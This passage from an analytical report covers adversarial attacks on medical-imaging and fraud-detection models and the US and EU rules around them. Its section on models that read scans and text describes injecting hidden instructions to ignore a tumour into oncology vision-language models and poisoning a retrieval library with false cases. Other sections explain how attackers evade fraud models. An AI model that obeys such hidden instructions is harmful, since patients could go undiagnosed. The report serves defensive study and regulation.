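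Small datasets increase the risk of membership inference as well. Eniolade explains that models trained on a small group of patients tend to memorise them, and that the size of the leak depends on how much better a model does on its training data than on new data. A very simple attack shows the connection. The attacker takes a scan whose diagnosis they already know, asks the model to read it, and guesses that the scan was in the training data if the model is right. If half of the scans in question were in the training data, the attacker's accuracy is

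$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{new}}}{2}$$

where *A*<sub>train</sub> is the model's accuracy on its training scans and *A*<sub>new</sub> its accuracy on new ones. With 99% and 85%, the attacker is right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Better attacks use the model's confidence scores. In one well-known method, the attacker trains several "shadow" models on data of their own, observes how confident these are about scans they have and have not seen, and uses the difference to judge the real model.

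The attacker must already have a copy of the patient's scan, which limits the harm, although membership in a study of one disease can still reveal a diagnosis. Differential privacy reduces this risk, but the noise it adds during training usually hurts accuracy most when the dataset is small, which is also when hospitals most need the protection.

### Models that read scans and text

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which take in an image and a question and reply in words. These models can be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) by adding instructions to ignore a tumour to the text or image given to the model, sometimes in lettering too faint for a person to notice. All four commercial models they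 tested were susceptible. Newer models may resist better, but attackers can still put instructions in images. Scans often carry printed labels, such as the patient's position, so text on a scan does not look suspicious, and a system cannot simply reject every image that contains text.

Attackers can also target the material such a model looks up. A retrieval system searches a library of earlier scans and reports for similar cases and gives them to the model with the question. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, assumed that outsiders can contribute cases to this library during routine updates. They added false cases in which the report contradicts the image, for example by describing an abnormal scan as normal.

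The heaviest attack on a collection of chest X-rays lowered the F1 score of the medical model LLaVA-Med from 58.0 to 47.1 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.) Another model, Qwen-VL, fell from 75.5 to 68.2 on a different collection. Scores were slightly higher with false images alone, but false reports lowered scores, most of all when combined with false images. The paper's summary gives LLaVA-Med's lowest score as 51.4, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

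This attack is a form of data poisoning that does not touch the training data, so a manufacturer that protects only its training set would miss it. It is easier to fix than ordinary poisoning because the hospital can delete the false cases without retraining the model.

### Clinician review as a safeguard

In medical imaging, a trained person usually looks at the same input as the model, a safeguard that many other uses of machine learning lack. If the radiologist reads the scan independently, an attack that causes only the model to err should have little effect on the diagnosis. Pal and colleagues' results support this for atelectasis, where the clinician's reading rarely changed.

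The safeguard is weaker when the radiologist sees the model's answer first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20% among inexperienced readers and from about 82% to about 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment involved no attacker, but a wrong suggestion influences readers the same way whether or not an attacker caused it.

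A radiologist's review can also come too late. Some models only sort the radiologist's list so that urgent cases come first. An altered scan of a brain haemorrhage might wait for hours at the bottom of that list, and a correct reading would not undo the delay. If a hospital or an insurer lets the model decide on its own, no radiologist reviews the scan.

US regulators have given mixed signals about how much to rely on review. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software counts as a medical device. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion. Software that analyses medical images still counts as a device because it is not eligible for the exemption from device status.

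The FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. It would rate risk partly by how independently a device acts, so a function that a clinician continuously supervises would rank lower than an autonomous one, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is not policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If the idea becomes policy, manufacturers will have a reason to cite supervision to get a lower risk rating. The mammography results suggest that they should first show that supervision works, for example by giving radiologists some altered scans with the model's wrong answers and counting how many errors they catch.

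### Do the rules require a test against adversarial examples?

None of the main US or EU rules for medical devices prescribes a test with adversarial examples. The table shows these rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Legal force | What it covers | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US device law | Binding for "cyber devices" | Plans for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, updates, a list of software components | Not mentioned |
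| FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance | Recommendation | Threat models, controls, security tests | Not named in the list of tests |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Risks specific to AI | Evasion is a listed risk, but no fixed test or pass mark |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding for healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Electronic patient records | Not mentioned |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Binding | Information security and unauthorised access | Not mentioned |

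The AI Act comes closest, because Article 15 names adversarial examples, but it does not apply to devices until August 2028 and lets manufacturers choose the test.

### The FDA's cybersecurity rules

Since March 2023, Section 524B has applied to any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA counts even a device with only a USB port. Almost any commercial scan reader will meet this definition. Manufacturers must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, keep the device and related systems secure, provide updates, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists all the software components in the device.

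In the guidance, the FDA explains how it expects manufacturers to meet these duties. It advises them to treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an adversary can "alter, drop, and replay packets". This almost exactly describes how Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans, and a manufacturer that follows the advice would check the origin of every incoming scan. The FDA also asks for an analysis of attacks that could harm many patients at once, which would cover a poisoned model that the manufacturer sends to hundreds of hospitals.

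The FDA also addresses a problem with general risk scores. It considers the likelihood of a cyberattack impossible to estimate from past data, so it asks manufacturers to rate how easily someone could exploit a weakness. This makes sense for a field without recorded attacks on its models, but it does not help manufacturers decide whether protection against a rare attack justifies a loss of accuracy for every patient.

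The recommendations are less suited to attacks on the model itself. The listed tests include robustness to malformed and unexpected inputs, fuzz testing and penetration testing. In fuzz testing, a program sends large numbers of random or broken files to the software to see whether it crashes. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file with ordinary pixel values, so a device can pass every fuzz test and still misread it. A penetration tester could try adversarial examples, but the list doesn't specify them. The FDA says its security objectives apply to devices with AI, and the list is open-ended, so a reviewer could still ask for such a test.

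The FDA's approach to device changes fits machine learning badly. When a manufacturer changes a device, the FDA asks for full security documents only if the change may affect cybersecurity. One of its examples of a change unlikely to do so is a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged. This is reasonable for conventional software, but retraining an imaging model usually fits the same description and can introduce a backdoor or undo the effect of earlier adversarial training. The FDA will still consider known security concerns about the device, but a new backdoor is unlikely to be among them.

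### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, fills part of this gap. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, it supplements the general cybersecurity guidance. Manufacturers of cyber devices would have to address seven risks when they apply to market a product, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*: data poisoning, model inversion or theft, evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift. This list overlaps considerably with Article 15 of the AI Act, which suggests that regulators can agree on a general list of attacks even when their laws differ.

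The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version of the draft only on the B-list, for documents that the agency publishes if it has the resources. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. No final version seems to have appeared yet.

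The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a "dramatic increase" in the security questions the FDA asks manufacturers about machine learning devices, including questions about data poisoning (Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*). The FDA has also recognised CR515:2025, a report on the security of machine learning devices from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. According to Hogan Lovells, the report gives detailed advice on threat modelling for such devices, so it adds domain-specific guidance to a general method.

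Gerhart and Iyangar want regulators to go further and make robustness tests mandatory. The main arguments against this are the absence of known attacks and the danger that manufacturers would sacrifice accuracy to pass. A fixed test would also become outdated, as the step from pixel noise to generated images shows. These are good reasons not to set a pass mark yet, but weaker reasons not to test at all, because manufacturers could report results without having to reach a set score.

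Cost is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. Eniolade gave AI agents a written plan for a security audit of a clinical model, including an evasion attack and membership inference, but no ready-made code for the attacks. Two of the three language models he tried, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, completed all 18 of their audits correctly, at an average cost of less than a dollar each. The audited models worked with tables of patient data instead of scans, and the attacks were basic. Auditing an imaging model would take more computing, but a manufacturer could probably still afford it.

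### Privacy law and the EU device rules

The FDA leaves most of patient privacy to other laws. In a footnote to its cybersecurity guidance, the agency says it does not generally consider the loss of confidential health information a direct impact on a device's safety and effectiveness. It refers manufacturers to federal and state laws, including the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA).

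HIPAA's Security Rule requires healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors to assess risks to electronic patient records and protect their confidentiality, integrity and availability. It would cover the theft or alteration of archived scans. It fits membership inference less well, because manufacturers often train models on scans from which a hospital has removed names and other identifying details. HIPAA does not protect records once those details have been properly removed, but a model trained on them could still reveal that a particular person's scan was in the training data. The attack can therefore fall outside both the FDA's rules, which address safety, and HIPAA's, which address identifiable records.

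In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, issued an opinion on how EU data protection law applies to models trained on personal data. Under the opinion, such a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, including through queries, is insignificant. A manufacturer that wants to call its scan reader anonymous therefore has a reason to test for membership inference, even though device law does not require it.

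The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers security in a few general sentences in its first annex. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of information security. They must protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended. They also have to specify the minimum IT security hospitals must provide.

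These duties clearly cover a break-in at the archive or on the manufacturer's servers. As with Article 15, it is less clear that they cover insiders, such as a clinic that sends its own altered scan through the normal channel. The phrase "state of the art" is more likely than the other wording to cover such cases, because as attacks on scan readers become better known, an assessor could argue that a competent manufacturer would test for them. Until a standard or official guidance confirms this, assessors may reach different conclusions.

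### Changing a model after approval

A medical device manufacturer that discovers a new attack may want to retrain its model quickly, but it may need the regulator's permission before releasing the new version. In the US, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new application. In many other fields, engineers can release a new version as soon as it passes their tests.

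Manufacturers can avoid this delay by including a predetermined change control plan in their original application, so that the FDA can approve future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans for devices with AI. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that a plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. The manufacturer must also weigh the benefits and risks of the changes in the plan. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

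Such a plan could speed up security repairs. For example, a manufacturer could get permission to add newly published types of adversarial examples to the training data, as long as the model still finds at least 95% of the pneumonia cases in a fixed test set. The manufacturer could then respond to an attack in weeks, without a new application. The 95% minimum matters because adversarial training can reduce accuracy. If the retrained model fell below it, the change would be outside the plan and the manufacturer would have to apply again.

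Pre-approval also creates a risk when a plan allows regular retraining on new scans from hospitals, because known real-world poisoning attacks have relied on such continuous updating. An attacker who can add altered scans to a hospital's contribution could tamper with an approved device each time it is retrained, without a regulator reviewing the new version. A plan that permits retraining should therefore require the data checks and fallback versions that SecMLOps recommends, along with tests of each new version for backdoors and vulnerability to adversarial examples.

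## Fraud detection: adaptive criminals and the rules for payments

A bank can retrain and deploy a fraud model without a regulator's approval, a freedom that medical device makers lack. Banks need this freedom because criminals attack these models every day and change their methods when the old ones stop working.

### The path of a card payment

When someone pays online by card, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank's software represents the payment as numbers called features. Some come from the request, such as the amount, the type of shop and the delivery country. Others come from the bank's records, such as the age of the account or the number of payments in the past hour. A machine learning model uses these features to calculate a fraud score within a fraction of a second, because the customer is waiting.

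The bank approves payments with low scores and refuses those with high ones. For scores in between, it may ask the customer for a one-time code or send the case to an analyst. Most banks also use hand-written rules, such as a limit on the number of payments per minute.

A bank often learns only much later whether it judged a payment correctly. An analyst may settle a suspicious case in hours, but the bank usually discovers a missed fraud only when the cardholder reads a statement and complains. Card networks commonly allow about 120 days for complaints. Until the cardholder complains, the payment appears legitimate, so the most recent training data always contain some mislabelled frauds. The bank may also never find out whether a payment it refused was fraudulent.

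This delay gives criminals time to repeat a fraud that works. Suppose a gang finds a kind of payment that the model misses and makes 50 of them a day. If cardholders take 20 days to complain, the gang has made 1,000 payments before the first complaint arrives. The average fraudulent card payment in Belgium was €129 in 2025, according to WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026). At that average, the gang would have taken about €129,000.

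Late labels also make poisoning easier. A criminal could dispute genuine payments so that the bank labels them as fraud, or use an account honestly for months so that the model learns to classify a certain pattern as genuine. The risk is greater because banks keep retraining fraud models on new payments.

### Criminals who learn from refusals

Fraud pays well enough to support full-time attackers. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA) came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). Card fraud accounted for €1.3 billion of this, or 0.033% of the value of all card payments, and about 0.015% of card payments were fraudulent. Worldwide, card fraud cost $33.41 billion in 2024, according to the trade newsletter Nilson Report, as cited in *FraudBench*.

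UK Finance, the British banking association, thinks that better authentication and fraud detection are pushing criminals towards scams in which victims make the payment themselves. According to The Paypers' *UK Finance*, which reports on the association's data, criminals stole £659.5 million in the first half of 2026. Losses from these scams rose by 22%, while losses from unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen cards, fell by 2%.

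Criminals hardly need to fool the model in this kind of scam, because the payment comes from the customer's usual device with the correct password, and many of its features look normal. Gangs also combine methods. A single attack may involve impersonation, malware on a phone and several kinds of payment, according to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*, which summarises a report by the European Payments Council.

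A thief with stolen cards can learn from the model's answers. If the bank refuses a €400 phone, the thief may try one for €180, or the same phone in another shop. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, call an attack decision-based if it uses only the model's final answer, in this case a refusal. In a laboratory, researchers can query the model with almost no limit. A thief may lose the card after two or three refusals, so an attack that needs hundreds of queries could need hundreds of cards.

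Ordinary fraud therefore differs from a computed adversarial example. The thief makes a few large changes, guided by experience and tips from other criminals, instead of using an algorithm to find the best combination of small ones. The EBA and ECB sort fraud by how the criminal got the payment made, for example with stolen card details or by manipulating the payer, so their categories do not show whether anyone computed the payment's details to fool a model. Such attacks are probably rare, since criminals still earn billions with simpler methods, but a bank would have trouble recognising one.

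### Domain constraints and changeable fields

A domain constraint is a rule that real data in a field must satisfy. Payment and loan records have many such constraints, while photographs have few because almost any small change to a photograph gives another valid photograph. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who reviewed 53 studies of attacks on data in tables, divide these constraints into three kinds.

| Kind of constraint | Example of the rule | What an attack that ignores it may produce |
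|---|---|---|
| Structural | A card has exactly one brand | A card that is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard |
| Between features | A loan's instalment follows from its size, interest rate and term | A smaller loan with the old instalment |
| Mutability | The attacker cannot change a date of birth | A customer who is ten years older than yesterday |

The odd card in the first row results from one-hot encoding, which gives each card brand its own column and puts a 1 in the correct column and 0 in the others. An attack designed for images changes each of these columns a little, as if they were pixels.

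The rule for instalments is an exact equation:

$$\text{instalment} = L \cdot \frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}$$

Here *L* is the amount of the loan, *r* the monthly interest rate and *t* the number of months. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attacker lowers the loan to $9,000, they must also lower the instalment to $298.93, or the lender can tell that something is wrong.

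Whether an attacker can change a field is a separate question. For a thief with a stolen card, the fields might be sorted roughly as follows.

| Field | The thief's control over it |
|---|---|
| Amount, shop, time, delivery address | Free choice |
| Device, internet address, email address | Can change them at some cost |
| Payments in the past hour, usual spending | Can shift them only by making more payments |
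| Age of the account, credit history, the bank's internal risk scores | None |

The perturbation budget, borrowed from image research, fits such records badly. It is meant to keep a change invisible, but thieves want profit and do not need a payment to resemble the one they first planned. Cutting a €900 purchase to €9 might fool the model, but it would leave the thief with little to gain. A small change in numbers can also be a large change in meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed", which alters a single field and may rightly change the lender's decision.

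### How FraudBench tests a model

*FraudBench* compares ways of handling these constraints by testing them on four public datasets, one of which covers loan defaults rather than fraud.

| Dataset | Records | Share of fraud or default | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 284,807 | 0.17% | Card payments with anonymised features |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | Online payments |
| LCLD | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Loans from Lending Club |
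| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Simulated card payments |

The benchmark covers three families of model. The first is XGBoost, a common choice in banks, which combines many small decision trees. The second is a small neural network. The third is an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from XGBoost, the neural network and a logistic regression, which scores a payment with a weighted sum of its features.

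The main attack is CAPGD, a version of projected gradient descent for tabular data. It takes ten steps and may change each feature by at most 0.1 after scaling, which for a numerical feature means a tenth of its standard deviation. If payment amounts had a standard deviation of €200, the attack could change an amount by up to €20. CAPGD needs gradients, which decision trees do not provide, so the researchers compared models using Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help.

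They then evaluated the attacks under three protocols. Protocol A ignores the constraints. Protocol B takes the finished attacks from A and discards every record that breaks a rule. Protocol C builds the constraints into the attack, and it has two versions. C1 repairs the record after each step, for example by recalculating the instalment, and C2 also freezes the fields that an attacker cannot change. One step of C2 is:

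$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{G}\Big(\text{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(x^{(t)} + m \odot \Delta^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts with a proposed change Δ to the record *x*. The mask *m* has a 1 for each field the attacker can change and a 0 for each frozen one, so multiplying Δ by *m* (⊙) removes any changes to frozen fields. Proj<sub>ε</sub> keeps the total change within the budget, and Π<sub>G</sub> repairs the record.

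The researchers measured the models with PR-AUC because accuracy is misleading when fraud is rare. A model that approved every payment in CCFD would be 99.83% accurate but catch no fraud. Precision is the share of alarms that are real frauds, and recall is the share of frauds that the model catches. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of fraud in the data, which is 0.035 in IEEE-CIS and 0.20 in the loans. The researchers also counted the records that changed the model's answer while satisfying all the rules.

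### Filtering attacks or building in the rules

The table gives the results for the neural network without any defence. The last three columns count valid, successful attacks, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, protocol A | Filtered afterwards (B) | Rules built in (C1) | Rules and frozen fields (C2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.0 | – | – |
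| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loans, a tester who filtered the attacks afterwards (protocol B) would find 3.7 successes and might call the model safe. With the rules and frozen fields built into the attack, the same budget produced 2,832.3 successes, about 765 times as many. The unconstrained attack changes the loan amount, interest rate and instalment separately, so the three almost never satisfy the equation. A real borrower who asks for a smaller loan automatically gets the matching instalment. The low count under protocol B is therefore due to a poorly designed attack and doesn't show that the model is robust.

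Freezing fields helped the attacker on the loans, even though the total number of changed answers was almost the same in C1 and C2, about 2,830. C1 repaired only the instalment, and 27% of its successful attacks still broke some other rule, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. Freezing the credit records probably kept these rules intact. The model also relied heavily on fields that the borrower could still change.

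IEEE-CIS shows the opposite pattern. Repairing the card columns raised the count from zero to 93.7, and freezing fields then cut it to 4.3. PR-AUC recovered to 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack. Most of the useful information in this dataset lies in features that the payment company computes and the attacker cannot edit. A bank could therefore design its model to rely less on fields that a thief chooses freely.

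The headline result comes from loan defaults, so it should be interpreted with care. In the two payment datasets with rules, the most realistic attack succeeded 4.3 times on IEEE-CIS and 13.0 times on Sparkov. The researchers used only a tenth of each dataset and a fifth of that for testing, so the test sets contained roughly 410 and 160 frauds, respectively. Even if every success was a fraud that went undetected, the attack would have hidden only about 1% of the frauds in the IEEE-CIS test set and 8% in the Sparkov one. The measure also counts any changed prediction as a success, including one that turns a good loan into a predicted default, which no borrower would want.

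Other choices may make the attack too weak. With a budget of 0.1, a column's value can fall only from 1 to 0.9 or rise only from 0 to 0.1. The repair step then restores the original category, so the attack can never change the card brand, although a thief with several cards can do so immediately. Some of the frozen features in IEEE-CIS are probably counts of earlier activity, which a thief could shift over time by making more payments. The researchers describe their budget as a first stress test and want later work to measure attacks by cost and profit.

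The protocol also changes which model looks best. Under Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC when the researchers ignored the constraints (0.109, against 0.037 for XGBoost). After filtering, XGBoost came first with 0.548 and the neural network last with 0.432. On the loans, XGBoost ranked first before filtering and the ensemble ranked first after it. The filtered ranking is also a poor basis for a bank's choice of model, because filtering misses the attacks that matter. The researchers did not run Square Attack with the rules built in, so XGBoost, the model a bank is most likely to use, was not tested against the realistic attack.

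### Adversarial training and input validation

*FraudBench* tested the defences under protocol C2, except on CCFD, where the researchers could not write rules because anonymisation hides what the features mean. The table gives PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
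| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets with rules. On the loan dataset, it raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.105, which is worse than random ordering, to slightly above the undefended model's score without attack. The test favoured this defence because the training and the attack used the same method and budget. The defence results also omit how the trained models perform on ordinary payments, which a bank would want to know first.

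The CCFD results are weak evidence because the test set contained only about ten frauds, so a difference of one fraud changes the score a lot. The ensemble did best on CCFD but very badly on the other two payment datasets, so a bank cannot assume that combining models makes them safer.

Input validation made no difference on the loans and did harm elsewhere. In this experiment, it meant pulling any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. An attack that moves each feature by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely triggers it. The limit also erases real extremes, such as an unusually large purchase, that may reveal a fraud. Checks against the actual rules of the data are more useful. They rejected nearly every attack that ignored the rules, and although they do not stop a careful attacker, they limit the attacker's options.

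Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, also found that adversarial training works well on Lending Club loans. Their attack followed nine rules and combined gradients with an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the most promising records. The best specialised model without a defence still classified 52.6% of the attacked cases correctly, and adversarial training raised this to 81.5%. Two newer general-purpose models, which make predictions from examples supplied with the question, classified only 8.5% and 10.2% correctly. A bank that replaces a specialised model with one of these could lose much of its protection against such attacks.

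### An attack without constraints

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a fraud detection model without applying the constraints on payments. They trained a logistic regression on CCFD, then used the fast gradient sign method to alter the frauds it had caught. Recall fell from 92% to 56%. They also report that the altered payments fooled a random forest, a different type of model.

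The attack moved every feature by 2.2, including all 28 anonymised ones. For one stolen payment, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time shifted by 2.2 seconds. A thief controls the amount and the time, but these hardly changed. The anonymised features are mixtures of original fields known only to the data's owner, so outsiders cannot tell whether any real payment could produce the new values. The result shows that the model is sensitive to its inputs. Fok and colleagues read it as evidence that fraud models are vulnerable, but it does not show that a criminal could exploit this sensitivity.

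Their finding that recall stops falling at 56%, however large the change, also looks doubtful. A logistic regression adds up weighted features, so moving every feature by the same step in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by the step size times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A large enough step should push every fraud below the threshold. Recall probably stops falling because the computed gradient rounds to zero when the model is almost certain, so the attack changes nothing. A bank that treated 56% as the lowest recall an attack could cause would overestimate its safety.

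General testing tools are starting to deal with invalid records. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) built AURORA, which works with any tabular data and gives less weight to attacks that are invalid or change the data too much. They tested it on a model that detects network intrusions. AURORA penalises mistakes in category columns, such as a card with two brands, but it would not catch a wrong loan instalment. The procedure for building rules into an attack can be general, but someone who knows loans still has to write the equation for instalments, and that equation does not apply to card payments.

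### The cost of false alarms

At a fraud rate of 0.17%, as in CCFD, a million payments include 1,700 fraudulent ones and 998,300 honest ones. If a defence raises the false positive rate by one percentage point, the bank stops another 9,983 honest payments, almost six times the number of frauds.

The model that Fok and colleagues attacked had a precision of 17% before the attack, so it stopped nearly five honest payments for every fraud it caught. Over the same million payments, it would catch 1,564 frauds and stop about 7,600 honest payments.

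Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how many extra frauds it catches. The break-even number is

$$k = \frac{H \cdot \Delta \cdot c}{V}$$

where *H* is the number of honest payments, Δ the rise in the false positive rate, *c* the cost of stopping an honest payment and *V* the average loss from a missed fraud. Suppose a wrongly refused payment costs the bank €2 in lost fees, phone calls and customers who switch to another card. With the Belgian average of €129 per fraud, the bank would have to catch 155 more frauds to break even, or about 9% of the 1,700.

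Fraud is much rarer in practice than in CCFD. At the European rate of about 0.015%, a million payments contain about 150 frauds. The extra percentage point of false alarms would still cost the same as 155 frauds, so the defence would lose money even if it caught all of them. A bank can therefore accept only a tiny rise in false alarms in return for robustness.

Asking the customer for a code costs the bank less than refusing the payment. If the request costs 20 cents in abandoned purchases, the break-even number falls to about 16 frauds. A thief who has only the card number will usually fail this check, even if the payment evades the model. In payments, the best protection against evasion may thus be a check outside the model. A radiologist's review has a similar role in medicine, but no bank could afford to have a person review every payment.

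### US guidance on model risk

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, a letter on model risk. American banks managed their models under it until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with joint guidance, SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the older documents that the OCC withdrew at the same time, including a statement on models that detect money laundering.

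The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers statistical models and ordinary machine learning, including those banks use to detect fraud. It excludes generative AI, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and fixed rules without a statistical basis, such as a limit on payments per minute. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

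Under the guidance, banks should have independent experts validate a model, usually before its first use, then monitor it and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They should do the same for models they buy, even when the seller keeps the code and data secret. The guidance does not mention attackers, adversarial examples or poisoning. It treats model risk as the danger that a model is wrong or misused, and it attributes declining model performance to changes in products, customers or markets.

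Some of the guidance still helps with security, though none of it obliges a bank to test for evasion. A bank that compares fraud scores with later complaints will notice when criminals have found a gap, but only after the complaints arrive. Independent reviewers could run an attack with built-in rules as part of validation. The agencies also advise banks to consider what happens when several models depend on the same data or method, which would cover a poisoned dataset shared by a fraud model and a credit model.

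In a 2026 report on risks to banks, the OCC listed data poisoning among the challenges of more advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework names fraud detection as one of the uses and has separate parts on cybersecurity and testing. However, a footnote refers examiners back to the April guidance for models that are neither generative nor agentic, a category that includes most fraud models. The framework creates no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

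The supervisory document that covers a bank's chatbot has a chapter on cybersecurity, but the one that covers its fraud model never mentions the criminals who constantly attack it. Examiners check a bank's computer security in separate IT examinations, which the FDIC is reviewing (FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*). Those examinations cover the bank's systems and suppliers, but a criminal can get a fraudulent payment past the model without breaking into any system. Apart from voluntary schemes such as the US Treasury's AI framework for finance, banks are largely left to connect model supervision with IT security themselves.

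### DORA and the EU payment rules

The EU puts more of its rules into binding law. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment companies and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Firms must manage the risks to their computer systems, report major incidents and test their systems regularly, at least once a year for those that support critical or important functions. Some larger firms, selected by authorities, must also undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. Contracts with suppliers must include security terms, which matters because many banks buy fraud scores from outside companies.

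DORA is general in that it treats a fraud model like any other software. Unlike Article 15 of the AI Act, whose high-risk rules do not cover fraud detection, it does not list attacks on machine learning. Theft of the model's weights or a break-in at the training database clearly falls under DORA. But a thief who finds a payment that the model accepts has not compromised any network, so the bank would normally record the loss as fraud, not as a security incident. Penetration testers could include evasion of the fraud model in their scenarios, which would be a sensible use of an exercise the bank must pay for anyway.

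The rules for payments regulate the model by its results. The EU's second Payment Services Directive normally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, which means customers must prove their identity with two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. A bank or payment company can skip this for a remote payment if it analyses the risk in real time, finds it low, and keeps its overall fraud rate under a limit. The limits for remote card payments are as follows.

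| Largest payment that may skip authentication | Highest fraud rate, by value | Fraud allowed per €1 billion of payments |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €1.3 million |
| €250 | 0.06% | €600,000 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €100,000 |

The firm calculates the rate over 90 days. If the rate exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row, the firm must stop using the exemption for payments of that size. Firms use the exemption widely for remote card payments, especially in larger markets, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Losing the exemption is expensive because every extra step makes some customers abandon the payment.

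This is a rare example of a numerical threshold in law that bears directly on a model's performance against real attackers. If criminals learn to evade the model, fraud rises and the firm loses a privilege, so nobody has to agree on a perturbation budget or choose a test attack. Unlike the SecMLOps pass marks, the thresholds are based on the harm that regulators will tolerate.

The approach works only because fraud is frequent and easy to count. It would be useless for systems that read medical scans, which have no known attacks to count, and unacceptable for self-driving cars if it meant waiting for accidents. Even in payments, it has gaps. Late complaints delay the figures, so a firm could keep its exemption for months after criminals have found a weakness. Because the limits are public, a thief can keep each purchase below €250 in the hope of avoiding authentication. The rules also do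 not limit false alarms, so a firm could meet its target by refusing many honest customers.

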